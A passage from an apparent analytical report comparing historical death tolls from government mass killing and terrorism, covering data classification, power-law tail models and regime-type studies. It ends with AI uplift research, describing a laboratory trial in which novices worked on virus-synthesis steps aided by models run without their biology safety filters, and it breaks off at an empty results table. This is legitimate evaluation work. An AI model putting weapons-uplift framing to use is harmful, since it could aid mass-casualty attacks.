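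This count includes soldiers killed in war as well as murdered civilians. World War I is one of the ten largest events, and most of its dead were soldiers, whom Rummel's total and the one-sided series both leave out. The threshold of 100,000 excludes every terrorist attack in history, so the non-governmental share consists of rebellions and other large conflicts.

Althaus and co-authors leave out accidental famines and pandemics because they want to know what people with great power would choose to do, and they think deliberate killing is better evidence of this than deaths from incompetence or neglect. That is reasonable for their purpose, but historians of the Soviet and Chinese famines have not agreed on where to draw the line between deliberate and accidental deaths. Adding 30 million deaths from the Great Leap Forward would raise the totalitarian share from 60% to about 64%. Adding the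 famines of British India would raise the share of either democracies or authoritarian governments, depending on how one classifies Britain, a parliamentary country that ruled India without its people's consent.

They say that they are not historians and are unsure about many of the classifications and death tolls, especially the toll for the Dungan Revolt, a nineteenth-century Muslim uprising in China. The broad result can withstand much of this uncertainty, since totalitarian regimes would still account for the largest share if a quarter of their deaths moved to the authoritarian row. The figure for non-governmental killing is much less reliable, because a single large rebellion could double it.

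### Forces that are hard to classify

The **Taiping Rebellion** is one such case. A religious movement fought China's Qing dynasty from 1850 to 1864, in a war that killed more than 20 million people. By 1853 the rebels had taken Nanjing, and they ruled a large territory from it for eleven years, with their own laws, taxes and civil service examinations. UCDP's rule would make them a non-state group because the emperor still held Beijing, but Rummel would have called them a government. Twenty million deaths are about 8% of the total in the dataset, or roughly the whole non-governmental share. Neither label accounts for all the deaths, because Qing armies also massacred civilians, and many people died of hunger and disease.

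**Leopold's Congo** raises the opposite problem. The Congo Free State was internationally recognised as a state, so UCDP's definition counts it as a government. But it was Leopold's private property, and companies he allowed to collect rubber used armed men to force people to work. Althaus and co-authors regard greed as the main cause. At Rummel's estimate of 10 million deaths, the Congo accounts for about 4% of their total. Treating it as a private business would add about four percentage points to the non-governmental share. Treating it as a possession of Belgium, which had an elected parliament, could more than double the share attributed to democracies. The Congo is a more relevant precedent than Stalin's Soviet Union for a writer like Howard, who fears companies that become more powerful than states.

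In the Uppsala data, reclassifying state-backed militias and rebels would shift the most deaths between governments and armed groups. UCDP counts the Interahamwe, the militia that carried out much of the Rwandan genocide, as part of the government, according to UCDP's *Government of Rwanda*. This seems right, since the remaining leaders of the government gave the order to kill. But Eck and Hultman's figures for non-state groups include other militias that support governments. If UCDP had counted the Rwandan militias as a separate group and attributed half of the country's deaths to them, its data would show armed groups killing more civilians than governments since 1989, even with Rwanda included.

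The Rwandan Patriotic Front, the rebel group that ended the genocide, also killed civilians. UCDP, which lists the Front by its French initials, *FPR*, attributes these deaths to a non-state group until July 1994. From then on the Front, still under the same commanders, controlled the state, and UCDP counts its killings as the government's.

Two years later, the new Rwandan government backed the AFDL, a rebel alliance fighting to overthrow the ruler of neighbouring Zaire. UCDP attributes 30,110 civilian deaths to the AFDL in 1996, the highest figure for any armed group in a single year between 1989 and 2014, and another 5,016 in 1997. Many victims were Rwandan refugees. The next highest figure in those years is 8,360, for the Bosnian Serb forces in 1995. Most of those victims died in the massacre at Srebrenica. The Bosnian Serb forces served a self-declared republic that Serbia had armed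 and paid for. Together, the AFDL and the Bosnian Serb forces account for a quarter of all civilians killed by armed groups in 1989–2014.

The RSF grew out of militias that Sudan's government had armed to fight rebels in Darfur. The government made them an official force in 2013, and they remained one until they turned against the army. If the RSF had destroyed El Fasher in 2022, UCDP would presumably have attributed the deaths to the state.

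The following table starts from the Uppsala figures without Rwanda and moves these forces to the government side.

| Classification, 1989–2025 without Rwanda | Governments | Armed groups | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As UCDP has it | 190,000 | 310,000 | 0.6 to 1 |
| AFDL and Bosnian Serbs moved | 230,000 | 270,000 | 0.9 to 1 |
| RSF at El Fasher moved as well | 290,000 | 210,000 | 1.4 to 1 |

Three labeling decisions are enough to reverse the result. Chae repeats a related worry that as governments leave more of their killing to loosely attached militias over time, the number of deaths attributed to governments falls, although the same people may be giving the orders.

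Islamic State adds less to the totals than its reputation suggests. UCDP attributes 4,186 civilian deaths to it in 2014, over a third of that year's non-state toll but about 1% of the toll since 1989. At the time it governed several million people in Iraq and Syria, running courts and collecting taxes, so under Rummel's rule its killings there would count as democide.

The AFDL, the Bosnian Serbs, Islamic State and the RSF all had thousands of armed men and held towns, unlike the private attacker in the argument about AI. They killed with ordinary weapons, and the AFDL and the RSF killed tens of thousands of people within months. Groups outside government have therefore killed on a large scale when they had an army, which is some evidence that private attackers have killed few people because they lacked the means. The September 11 hijackers had no army with them, and their victims make up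 about 1% of the civilians armed groups have killed since 1989.

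## Statistical models of very large killings

A terrorist attack would have to kill 8 million people to raise the terrorist death toll for 1970–1999 to that of governments. No attack has killed even a thousandth of that number, so nobody can estimate the chance of one that large by counting past cases. Statisticians instead fit a curve to the attacks that have happened and extend it to larger ones. The estimate depends mostly on whether the curve has a *heavy tail*, meaning that rare, very large events account for much of the total.

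### How a power law works

City populations have a heavy tail. Clauset and colleagues point out that the 600 largest American cities averaged about 166,000 people in 2000. If their sizes followed a bell curve, the largest would have had under 800,000 people, but New York had 8 million. Human height doesn't have a heavy tail, because nobody is three times as tall as the average adult. If heights were spread out like city sizes, one American would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

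The most common model of a heavy tail is a *power law*, in which making an event ten times larger always makes it rarer by the same factor. Attacks that kill at least 100 people are about 25 times rarer than attacks that kill at least 10, and attacks that kill at least 1,000 are about 25 times rarer again. For an attack that has already killed at least *m* people, the chance that it reaches *x* deaths is

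P = (x / m)^−(α − 1)

The exponent α measures how quickly attacks become rarer as they get larger, so a lower α means a heavier tail. Clauset and Woodard estimate it at 2.4 for attacks with at least 10 deaths. The chance that such an attack reaches 1,000 deaths is therefore 100^−1.4, or about 1 in 630, and the chance of a million is 100,000^−1.4, or 1 in 10 million. The RAND-MIPT database records 994 attacks with at least 10 deaths over forty years, or about 25 a year. Combining that rate with these probabilities gives the waiting times below.

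| Deaths | Chance, given at least 10 deaths | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 25 | 1 year |
| 1,000 | 1 in 630 | 25 years |
| 2,749 (New York, September 11) | 1 in 2,600 | 105 years |
| 10,000 | 1 in 16,000 | 640 years |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 million | 400,000 years |

The last row extends the curve to an attack more than 300 times deadlier than any in the data, where small errors in α matter much more. Lowering α from 2.4 to 2.3, which is within the margin of error, makes a 1,000-death attack 1.6 times as likely and a million-death attack three times as likely.

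### The probability of an attack like September 11

In their 2007 study, Clauset and colleagues found that a power law with α of 2.38 closely matched the 547 attacks that killed at least 12 people. The power-law pattern lasted through the end of the Cold War, but α rose from about 2 to about 2.5 after 1998, when the RAND-MIPT database began to include many more domestic attacks. They also tested a standard model that uses countries' politics and economies to predict how often they suffer terrorism. When they used it to predict deaths instead, its predictions were always below 10 per attack.

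They concluded that September 11 belonged to the same pattern as smaller attacks. Clauset and Woodard estimated the probability that at least one attack between 1968 and 2007 would kill 2,749 people or more. They first removed September 11 from the data so that it could not influence the fitted curves. Then they drew thousands of random samples from the remaining attacks, fitted a power law to each sample, calculated the probability from each fit and took the average. They repeated this with two other heavy-tailed curves, the log-normal and the stretched exponential, which eventually fall faster than any power law.

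| Curve | Probability, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, cutoff estimated from the data | 35% | 18–67% |
| Power law, cutoff fixed at 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

Even the lowest estimate is too high for September 11 to count as a freak event. This conclusion is fairly secure because it doesn't depend on the power law being the right curve. Using the Global Terrorism Database instead gave an estimate of 53%, with a wide interval of 12% to 85%.

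Clauset and Woodard also forecast the probability of another such attack in 2012–2021. With about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, roughly the level of 2007, the three curves gave a probability of 19–46%. With 400 attacks a year the range was 4–12%, and with 10,000 it was 64–94%.

No attack that large happened in those ten years. The deadliest, Islamic State's murder of cadets near Tikrit in 2014, killed about 1,500 people. If there were about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, the power law gave this outcome a 54% chance and the log-normal 81%, so it is only weak evidence about which curve is right. If there were closer to 10,000, the chances were 6% and 36%, which would favour the log-normal by about six to one. Deaths from terrorism reached their recorded peak in 2014, so the number of attacks was probably well above the 2007 level for part of the decade. But the Global Terrorism Database lists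 almost three times as many deadly attacks as RAND-MIPT for nearly the same years, so its later figures can't be compared directly with these scenarios.

### Heavier tails and infinite averages

Some kinds of attack have a heavier tail than others. For international attacks, where the attackers and victims come from different countries, Clauset and Woodard estimate α at 1.93. These made up only 12% of the deadly attacks in the database, but they alone gave a 48% probability (31–61%) of an attack the size of September 11. Attacks in rich countries also have a heavier tail. In *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism*, Clauset and Young counted the dead and injured together and found an exponent of 1.71 for attacks in seven large industrial economies and 2.5 for attacks elsewhere. They had no firm explanation, but suggested that industrialisation might give small groups more destructive means.

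Clauset and colleagues also compared weapons, again counting the injured as well as the dead:

| Weapon | Attacks | α |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical or biological | 19 | 1.5 |
| Fire | 133 | 1.9 |
| Other, including the September 11 attacks | 1,000 | 2.2 |
| Firearms | 4,603 | 2.4 |
| Explosives | 4,869 | 2.5 |
| Knives | 254 | 2.6 |

The chemical and biological figure is the most relevant to fears about AI and the least reliable. It comes from 19 attacks, and the database overstates the casualties of the largest, Aum's attack on the Tokyo subway. Taken literally, an α of 1.5 and one such attack every two years imply an attack with a million casualties about once in 2,000 years. But the margin of error on α is ±0.2, so the interval could be anywhere from about 130 years (α = 1.3) to about 32,000 years (α = 1.7), a range too wide to be useful for planning. For attacks the size of September 11,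 Clauset and Woodard put the forty-year probability at 2% for chemical and biological weapons and 37% for explosives. The chemical and biological estimate was lower because the rarity of these attacks outweighed their heavier tail.

When α is 2 or less, the theoretical average number of deaths per attack is infinite. When α is 2.4, attacks ten times larger are 25 times rarer, so each tenfold increase in size adds only 40% as many deaths as the one before, and the total stays finite. When α is 2, attacks ten times larger are ten times rarer, so each tenfold increase adds the same number of deaths and the total grows without limit. When α is 1.93, each tenfold increase adds about 17% more deaths than the one before.

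For α above 2, the average toll of attacks that kill at least *m* people is m(α − 1)/(α − 2). With *m* at 10, this is 35 deaths when α is 2.4 and 110 when α is 2.1. The model's average is infinite when α is 2 or below, but the real average can't be, since no attack can kill more people than are alive. When α is close to 2 or below it, the real average depends mainly on how many people the worst possible attack could kill, and past attacks contain almost no information about that.

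### Criticism of the fitted curves

Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, tested the method on artificial data for which they knew the true probability of a catastrophic attack. A 90% interval should contain the true value in 90% of trials. The share was close to 90% in four of their six set-ups, but only 64% and 71% in the other two. The 71% result came from data that followed a power law only approximately. The method tended to start the tail too early and make it too heavy, which exaggerates the chance of very large attacks. Real attacks probably follow a power law only approximately too, so the intervals in the table above may well be too narrow.

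The choice of where the tail begins can greatly change the estimate. Looking only at attacks in rich countries, Clauset and Woodard put the probability of an attack the size of September 11 (2,749 deaths) at 3% when they estimated the cutoff from the data and 23% when they fixed it at 10 deaths. The data also don't show which curve is right. In 2007, Clauset and his co-authors confidently rejected the log-normal, but in 2013 Clauset and Woodard found that it fitted about as well as the power law. For an attack the size of September 11, the choice between the two curves changes the estimated probability by a factor of about three. At a million deaths the gap would be far larger, because the log-normal falls away faster and faster.

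In *Editorial*, Paddock (2013) reports that other discussants questioned whether attacks are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Attacks clearly aren't fully independent, since one group often carries out a series of them. Clauset and Woodard accept that the assumption is false in detail and unlikely to hold over very long periods, but they think it works well enough for the whole world over a few decades. The assumption is plausible for attacks of the sizes in their data, but much harder to defend for an attack that would need a different weapon.

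### How much state killing rests on three regimes

Deaths from mass violence by governments are even more concentrated in a few events than deaths from terrorism are. The data behind *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* cover 116 events, including wars. The ten worst account for 68% of the deaths and averaged 18 million deaths each, while the other 106 averaged 0.8 million.

Rummel's data are similarly concentrated. The table below starts from the corrected total of 140 million and removes the regimes with the largest counts.

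| Regimes removed | Deaths removed (millions) | Remaining total (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 140 |
| Nazi Germany | 21 | 119 |
| Soviet Union | 28 | 112 |
| People's Republic of China | 35 | 105 |
| All three | 84 | 56 |

Three of the 218 regimes account for 60% of the deaths. The remaining 56 million doesn't depend on the dispute over Stalin, because the Soviet Union is one of the three. It doesn't depend much on the Chinese famine either. When the three famines are included, removing the three regimes lowers the total from 172 million to 58 million.

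The familiar figure of 100 million depends on these three regimes, but governments killed far more people than terrorists even without them. The other governments killed about 560,000 people a year, nearly 120 times the terrorist average for 1970–1999. If Rummel's figures for them are twice the true numbers, the ratio is still almost 60 to 1.

September 11, the deadliest attack in the Global Terrorism Database, accounts for less than 1% of the roughly 460,000 deaths recorded there for 1970–2019. Terrorism has killed people mostly through thousands of small attacks in insurgencies, while governments have killed mostly through a few enormous campaigns. A terrorist attack that killed millions would therefore depart from the historical pattern, whereas another regime like Stalin's would not.

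The leave-out test measures how much the total depends on a few cases. Forecasts should still include those cases, just as they should include September 11. But three cases are very few for estimating a rate. If such regimes appear at random, observing three in a century gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 8.8 per century for the true average. At 28 million deaths each, and with the other 56 million deaths unchanged, the expected toll for a century like the twentieth could be from about 70 to 300 million. This range is probably too narrow, because the regimes were not independent. The Soviet Union, for example, supported the Chinese Communists before they took power.

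### Why past averages mislead

Suppose each century has a 1% chance of a war that kills a billion people. That chance adds 10 million deaths to each century's expected toll, but on average 99 centuries out of 100 have no such war. A historian who estimates the expected toll from one of those 99 centuries will get a figure 10 million too low, while one who writes just after the war and uses that century's deaths will get a figure far too high.

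*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) tries to correct for this. It uses 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years that each killed more than 3,000 people. Most are wars, but the dataset also includes the killings by Stalin's and Mao's regimes. The tail of the death tolls is so heavy that their average appears to be infinite, with an α of about 1.7 in the notation used here.

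Since deaths can't exceed the world's population, Cirillo and Taleb transformed the death tolls so that the upper limit became infinite, fitted a heavy-tailed curve to the transformed data, and converted the result back to real deaths. They call the resulting average the shadow mean, and it accounts for events too rare to have happened yet. For conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths, after scaling past tolls to today's population, the average in the data is about 18 million deaths and the shadow mean is about 37 million. With a threshold of 50,000 deaths, the shadow mean is almost three times the average in the data.

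Disputes about individual death tolls, such as those for Yugoslavia, Ukraine and China, make little difference to how heavy the tail is, though they do affect the totals. Estimates of deaths in the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China, for instance, range from 8 to 36 million. Cirillo and Taleb replaced single figures with random values between the lowest and highest estimates, and α barely changed. They also removed up to a tenth of the larger conflicts at random, and the average still appeared to be infinite in more than 99% of trials.

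The shadow mean itself is less certain. It is higher than the observed average largely because it allows for conflicts deadlier than any on record. The worst conflict in the data killed 19% of the people then alive, so the size of the correction depends on whether the same curve holds from 19% up to the whole of humanity. Cirillo and Taleb argue that modern weapons and communications make these deadlier wars possible for the first time. If so, there is little reason to expect a curve fitted largely to wars without those weapons to give the right probability.

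Their point about quiet periods is stronger. Conflicts that killed at least 10 million people came about 133 years apart on average. If they occur at random, there is a 69% chance of half a century without one even when the underlying danger has not changed. After scaling for population, the average gap is 52 years and the chance is 38%. Taleb's later book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) repeats the warning that year-to-year changes in the average understate the risk of violent conflict.

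This matters for choosing between the ratios of 290 to 1 and 60 to 1. A few decades without a regime like Stalin's or Mao's is too short a time to show that the danger has gone, so anyone who prefers the lower ratio because they think such regimes will not return needs evidence about how governments have changed.

Correcting for missing extremes would probably raise the average for governments more than for terrorists, because wars and state killings have the heavier tail. Clauset and colleagues cite an α of 1.8 for wars and about 2.4 for terrorist attacks. If past patterns hold, heavy tails therefore support the death-toll argument.

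### Whether past patterns will hold

Researchers have proposed two explanations for the pattern in terrorist attacks, and both show how it could change. In *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks*, Clauset and Wiegel (2009) model terrorist cells that merge and fall apart at random, with each attack killing in proportion to the size of the cell. The model predicts an α of 2.5, close to the real figure, and that α stays the same however cells break up. Police who only break up cells would therefore not make large attacks relatively rarer. But the model assumes that killing ten times as many people takes ten times as many attackers. A technology that let five people kill as many as fifty can now would undermine that assumption.

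The other explanation, from Clauset and colleagues, is that longer planning makes an attack deadlier but gives the police more time to stop it. If the potential death toll doubles with each month of planning and the police stop 62% of plots every month, an attack that takes one month longer can kill twice as many people but is only 38% as likely to happen. This trade-off produces an α of 2.4.

Both explanations give roughly the right exponent, so the exponent can't show which is correct. Both are very simple, and Clauset and colleagues call theirs a toy model. They warn that policies aimed at the causes of terrorism could break the pattern they found.

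According to the fitted curves, another attack the size of September 11 is quite likely within several decades if attacks continue as they did between 1968 and 2007. The curves can't give a usable probability for an attack that kills a million people, because the data contain nothing close to that size and the estimate changes enormously with the choice of curve. They also can't show what happens if the process that produces attacks changes, as people who worry about AI misuse expect it to.

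The planning model gives a rough estimate of how much such a change could matter. If AI made the potential death toll quadruple with each month of planning instead of doubling, while the police still stopped 62% of plots each month, α would fall from 2.4 to 1.7. With the same 25 attacks a year of at least 10 deaths, the average wait for a million-death attack would drop from 400,000 years to about 130. But if AI also helped the police stop 86% of plots each month, α would return to 2.4.

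## Studies of which governments kill

Three of the 218 regimes in Rummel's data account for 60% of the corrected total of 140 million deaths, while about two-thirds of the century's governments killed nobody, as far as he could find. An average over all governments therefore fits very few of them. Political scientists who have compared countries to learn which governments kill mostly agree that mass killing starts in a war or political crisis and is more likely when nobody can stop the rulers. They agree less about the role of ideology, and their evidence that democracies are safer applies mainly to how democracies treat their own citizens.

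### Rummel's theory of power

Rummel argues in his book *Power Kills* that rulers who can do as they like may kill to get rid of opponents or to remake society, while rulers who have to win elections and put up with independent newspapers, churches and businesses usually can't. *Democracy, Power, And Democide* tests this theory on state regimes from 1900 to 1987. It treats each change of political system as a new regime, so the Kaiser's Germany, the Weimar Republic and Hitler's Germany count as three.

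He scored each regime from 0 to 9 for democracy and from 0 to 9 for totalitarianism, meaning control over the economy, religion and private life as well as politics. He then combined the scores:

power = totalitarian score + (9 − democracy score)

A full democracy scores 0 and a fully totalitarian state scores 18. The outcome was the logarithm of the number of people the regime killed, so an increase from 1,000 to 10,000 deaths counts as much as one from 1 million to 10 million.

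The correlation between power and the number of people killed at home was 0.5, so power alone accounted for about a quarter of the variation. Rummel's *The Social Field and Democide* then added measures of war, rebellion, culture, ethnic diversity and wealth. Six measures together accounted for about 71% of the variation in total killing. The square of the power score, which gives extra weight to the totalitarian end of the scale, had the strongest effect, with a t-statistic of 7.9 (about 2 is enough for statistical significance). A country's size combined with its war deaths had nearly as strong an effect, while culture and wealth made little difference.

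The 71% overstates how much power explains, because Rummel compared the 141 state regimes that killed people with only 73 of the 291 that did not. He picked these 73 by hand, partly to include sharp changes in power from one regime to the next, which makes the relationship look stronger. The regression also fits some of the most important cases badly. It puts Nazi Germany's toll at nearly 5 million, against Rummel's count of 21 million, and the Soviet toll at over 100 million, against a corrected count of about 28 million.

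Rummel's results also depend on the choice of outcome. When he used the share of the population killed each year, his full set of measures explained only about 17% of the variation, and power had no significant effect. The Khmer Rouge killed one Cambodian in 12 each year, compared with one person in 952 for the Chinese Communists, whose total was 17 times as large. Very large death tolls depend on how many people a regime rules and for how long, as well as on the rate at which it kills.

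Rummel's measures of power and killing may also overlap. Anyone scoring Stalin's Soviet Union for totalitarian control would think of the terror and the labour camps, and those camps account for most of the deaths that Rummel attributed to Stalin. Rummel maintains that his data on killing are logically independent of his data on regimes.

Rummel also used a measure of political institutions, which covers how leaders take office and what limits them. It offers a partial check because a researcher can tell whether a country holds elections without knowing how many people its government has killed. This measure had no meaningful effect in the final regressions. Perhaps control over the whole of society is more dangerous than dictatorship alone, or perhaps the totalitarian score predicts killing well because it already reflects some of the killing. But the theory doesn't depend entirely on the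 totalitarian score. When Rummel left it out, the democracy score still predicted killing, and did so better than the measure of political institutions.

### Harff's model of genocide

In *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, Harff (2003) examines what makes mass murder more likely in a country already in crisis. The CIA commissioned the study to help with early warning. Her sample is 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. In 35 of them, a government or a rival authority set out to destroy a group of people. Harff calls this *genocide* if the killers define the group by its ethnicity or religion, and *politicide* if they define it by its political opposition. She sets no minimum death toll, so the killing of about 900 Baha'is in Iran counts.

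She found six risk factors, most of them measured a year before the killing began:

| Risk factor | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Autocratic government | 3.50 |
| Earlier genocide or politicide since 1955 | 3.39 |
| Little foreign trade | 2.58 |
| Ruling elite drawn mainly from an ethnic minority | 2.56 |
| Ruling elite with an exclusionary ideology | 2.55 |
| High level of upheaval over the previous 15 years | 1.70 |

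Autocracy has an odds ratio of 3.5, meaning that it multiplies the odds of mass murder by 3.5. In a crisis with none of the six factors, the probability of mass murder is 2.8%, and autocracy alone raises it to about 9%. A country in crisis with high past upheaval and little trade has an 11% chance of mass murder. Adding autocracy raises this to 30%, then a minority elite to 52% and an earlier genocide to 79%. Adding the sixth factor, an exclusionary ideology that justifies persecuting or eliminating certain categories of people, raises it to 90%.

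On the cases Harff had used to build it, the model correctly classified 26 of the 35 crises that led to mass murder and 66 of the 91 that did not, so 25 of its 51 alarms would have been false. *New Lessons Learned?* (Hazlett, 2011) re-examined the model with more than ten years of new data and found that, without adjustments, it gave no meaningful or usable forecast. The paper also casts doubt on two of the model's factors, earlier genocide and minority rule.

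The figure for autocracy applies only once a crisis has begun. Full democracies rarely have such crises. Partial democracies, which hold elections but lack other democratic features, have them more often than autocracies do, especially if they are poor. This offsets some of their advantage over autocracies and may help explain a result in *Development, Democracy, and Mass Killings* (Easterly 2006). In data from 1820 to 1998, mass killings were less likely at very high levels of democracy, but their likelihood did not fall steadily as countries became more democratic. The political scientist Matthew Krain found no consistent relationship between regime type and the onset or severity of genocide.

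### War as a reason to kill civilians

Harff lists 37 genocides and politicides that began between 1955 and 2001, two of which she merged with earlier ones in her statistics. All but one of the 37 started during or just after a war or a violent change of regime, and 24 coincided with an ethnic war.

War can also give a government a reason to kill. *Draining the Sea* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay 2004) examined 147 wars between 1945 and 2000 and found strong evidence that governments often use mass killing as a calculated strategy against guerrillas. Guerrillas are hard to defeat in battle but rely on local people for supplies, so an army may attack the villages that support them. Guatemala's army did this when it massacred some Mayan villagers and resettled others.

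A government can kill on this reasoning without wanting to purify society. Harff distinguishes such killings from ideological ones like Cambodia's, where a new elite came to power wanting a society without certain groups. Both kinds become more likely as a war gets worse, because the rulers feel more threatened.

The type of government may also affect how deadly a war becomes. Lacina's *Explaining the Severity of Civil War* (2006) found that low death tolls in internal conflicts were more strongly associated with democracy than with economic development or military strength. But the study counted combat deaths, so it is only indirect evidence about the murder of civilians.

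### How often mass killing begins

Harff's list can be used to estimate how often mass killing begins. She counts nearly 50 episodes since the Second World War, so about a dozen must have started before 1955. The table shows the number of episodes divided by the approximate number of independent countries with at least half a million people.

| Period | New episodes | Countries | Yearly chance per country |
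|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–54 | about 12 | 75 | 1.6% |
| 1955–59 | 2 | 85 | 0.5% |
| 1960s | 8 | 115 | 0.7% |
| 1970s | 14 | 135 | 1.0% |
| 1980s | 9 | 140 | 0.6% |
| 1990s | 4 | 160 | 0.3% |

The average risk of an episode is about 0.7% per country per year, which would give a country at that average a 30% chance of at least one episode in fifty years. But few countries are close to the average, since 27 of them account for all 37 episodes from 1955 on. Episodes fell from fourteen in the 1970s to four in the 1990s, a larger drop than chance would easily produce. Four episodes are too few for a precise rate, and the 95% confidence interval for the 1990s runs from under 0.1% to about 0.6% a year.

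Most of these episodes were much smaller than the ones that dominate Rummel's total. Only four of the 37 killed at least a million people by Harff's low estimates: Pakistan in 1971, Cambodia, Afghanistan, and Sudan from 1983. That is about one chance in 1,600 per country per year. Harff's list leaves out the famine of the Great Leap Forward, which would raise the chance to about one in 1,250.

At the end of 2001, such killing was going on only in Sudan and Angola, the fewest countries in thirty years. The decline may not have lasted. In 2025 Uppsala counted a record number of governments and groups killing civilians, although its threshold of 25 deaths is far lower than most of the tolls on Harff's list.

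The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing* (2025), from the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, ranks countries by their risk of a new mass killing, defined as the deliberate killing of at least 1,000 civilians within a year because they belong to a particular group. Myanmar, Chad and Sudan rank highest. The model uses 30 predictors, including coup attempts, battle deaths, past mass killings, infant mortality, censorship and repression of civil society, but none directly measures the rulers' ideology.

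India ranks fourth of 168 countries for risk of a new mass killing, and highest among those without large-scale violence already, according to The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities*. The model behind the ranking estimates a 7.5% chance of one before the end of 2026. If that covers 2025 and 2026, the years in the assessment's title, it is just under 4% a year, five to six times the average from Harff's list. So even a country near the top of the ranking will probably not have a new mass killing in that period. The model also includes killings by non-state groups, so India's rank doesn't mean that its government is likely to be the killer.

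### The record of democracies

The case for regarding democracies as safe is that courts and legislatures can stop a leader who orders killings, and voters can keep extremists out of office. Harff cites the political scientist Christian Davenport, among others, for this argument and calls it the domestic equivalent of the *democratic peace*, the theory that democracies don't fight each other.

Harff's list includes a democracy, Sri Lanka. In 1989 its elected government was close to losing a war against the JVP, a Marxist movement. The government let the military act as it chose, and death squads killed between 13,000 and 30,000 people within months. Many were young men and women from poor rural areas where the JVP had support, and most were Sinhalese, like the government's leaders. Harff calls such killing by a desperate elected government very rare.

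Democracies have a much worse record abroad than at home. Rummel found no significant relationship between a regime's power at home and the number of foreigners it killed. He explains this by arguing that in wartime even a democracy gives its armed forces secrecy and almost unlimited power within their own sphere. This is plausible, but he did not measure it. *Restraint or Propellant?*, a study of wars between states from 1900 to 2003, found that democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill over 50,000 noncombatants. Democracies may have had more bombers and larger navies, which would explain some of the difference, but their institutions still did not prevent these deaths.

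Democracies have also attacked civilians to defeat guerrillas. Downes's *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves* uses Britain's war against the Boers in South Africa (1899–1902) to study how indiscriminate violence can succeed against an insurgency. Britain had an elected parliament at the time, and its army had the same incentive to attack civilians as Guatemala's.

The statistical studies leave out much of colonial rule. Harff excluded killings in Angola in 1961–62 because Angola was then a Portuguese colony. Rummel's regressions underestimated killing by Portugal, a dictatorship for much of the century, because they contained no measure of forced labour in colonies. He published them years before he added 50 million colonial deaths to his total. According to *Civilized Barbarism*, most studies of civilian harm in wartime cover only civil wars or wars between states. The article names Valentino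 and his co-authors as the only ones to include colonial wars, but criticises them for not considering why colonial armies in particular might target civilians. The finding that democracies seldom kill their own people is therefore weak evidence of how they treat subjects who can't vote.

A country can also stop being a democracy. Harff's model missed nine mass killings, including one that began in Chile in 1973, after a coup, and one that began in the Philippines in 1972, when an elected president declared martial law. The model may have missed these two because it uses conditions from the year before, when both countries still had elected governments.

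Rummel's method also leaves out this danger. He treated Weimar and Nazi Germany as separate regimes, so none of the 21 million deaths he attributes to the Nazis counts against democracy. That makes sense for a study of how dictatorships behave, but a forecast of what a current democracy might do in the next fifty years has to include the chance that it becomes a dictatorship. The Nazi toll alone is about ten times the 2 million foreign deaths that Rummel originally attributed to all democracies.

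### Ideology and unchecked power

In Harff's data, exclusionary ideologies were twice as common in autocracies as in democracies, which makes it hard to separate the effects of ideology and autocracy. In a crisis with high past upheaval and little trade, her odds ratios imply a 24% chance of mass murder if the rulers have an exclusionary ideology, 30% if they are autocrats, and 52% if both are true. These figures are imprecise, because her significance levels imply a 95% interval for the odds ratio of roughly 0.9 to 7 for ideology and 1.1 to 10 for autocracy. The data include only 35 mass killings, too few to establish which of the two matters more or even to rule out that ideology has no effect of its own.

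Harff also defined ideology broadly. Her definition covers strict Marxist-Leninist states and apartheid South Africa, but also Turkey, because Turkey's secular nationalism excluded religious parties. Rummel's data are even less help, because his totalitarian score measures how far a state controls society, and the states with the most control usually exercised it in the name of an ideology.

A few countries committed mass killings with only unchecked power or only an exclusionary ideology. Idi Amin's Uganda had almost unchecked power but, in Rummel's description, no ideological reason for its killings. Harff gives a range of 50,000 to 400,000 deaths under Amin. In the nineteenth century, the United States and Australia had elected governments for white settlers, but indigenous peoples had no vote and an ideology justified destroying them. Harff mentions both countries as exceptions to the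 rule that democratic institutions restrain killing.

East Germany was a dictatorship with an exclusionary ideology throughout its history, and Harff classes Saudi Arabia's rulers as exclusionary too. Neither country appears on her list of mass killings, and neither had a civil war on the scale of Cambodia's or Sudan's in the years she studied. Such a dictatorship can thus last for decades without mass killing, but its record in those years is poor evidence of what it would do in a war it feared losing.

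## Studies of what AI changes for attackers and for states

Governments killed between 60 and 290 times as many people a year as terrorists did, depending on the period, but AI played almost no part in those deaths. The ratio will hold in future only if AI changes both death rates by the same factor or not at all. A ratio of 60 to 1 would fall to 20 to 1 if AI tripled only the deaths that attackers cause, and rise to 180 to 1 if it tripled only the deaths that governments cause.

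The studies below measure the two factors only indirectly, through smaller questions such as how much AI helps a beginner in a laboratory, or what governments do once they can watch people more closely. The evidence on attackers is recent but concerns skills rather than deaths. The best evidence on states is older, and much of it is about cameras, databases and internet monitoring rather than today's AI.

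### A laboratory trial with novices

*Uplift* is how much using an AI system increases a person's ability to complete a harmful task. Much of the worry about biological weapons comes from written tests on which the best language models have outscored experts. But a model can answer questions well without being able to teach a beginner to do the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory, in the largest public experiment of its kind.

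The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 access to the internet but not to language models. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The tasks represented the stages of making a virus from its known genetic sequence, but used a virus that does not cause disease. Participants received goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions about biology.

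| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
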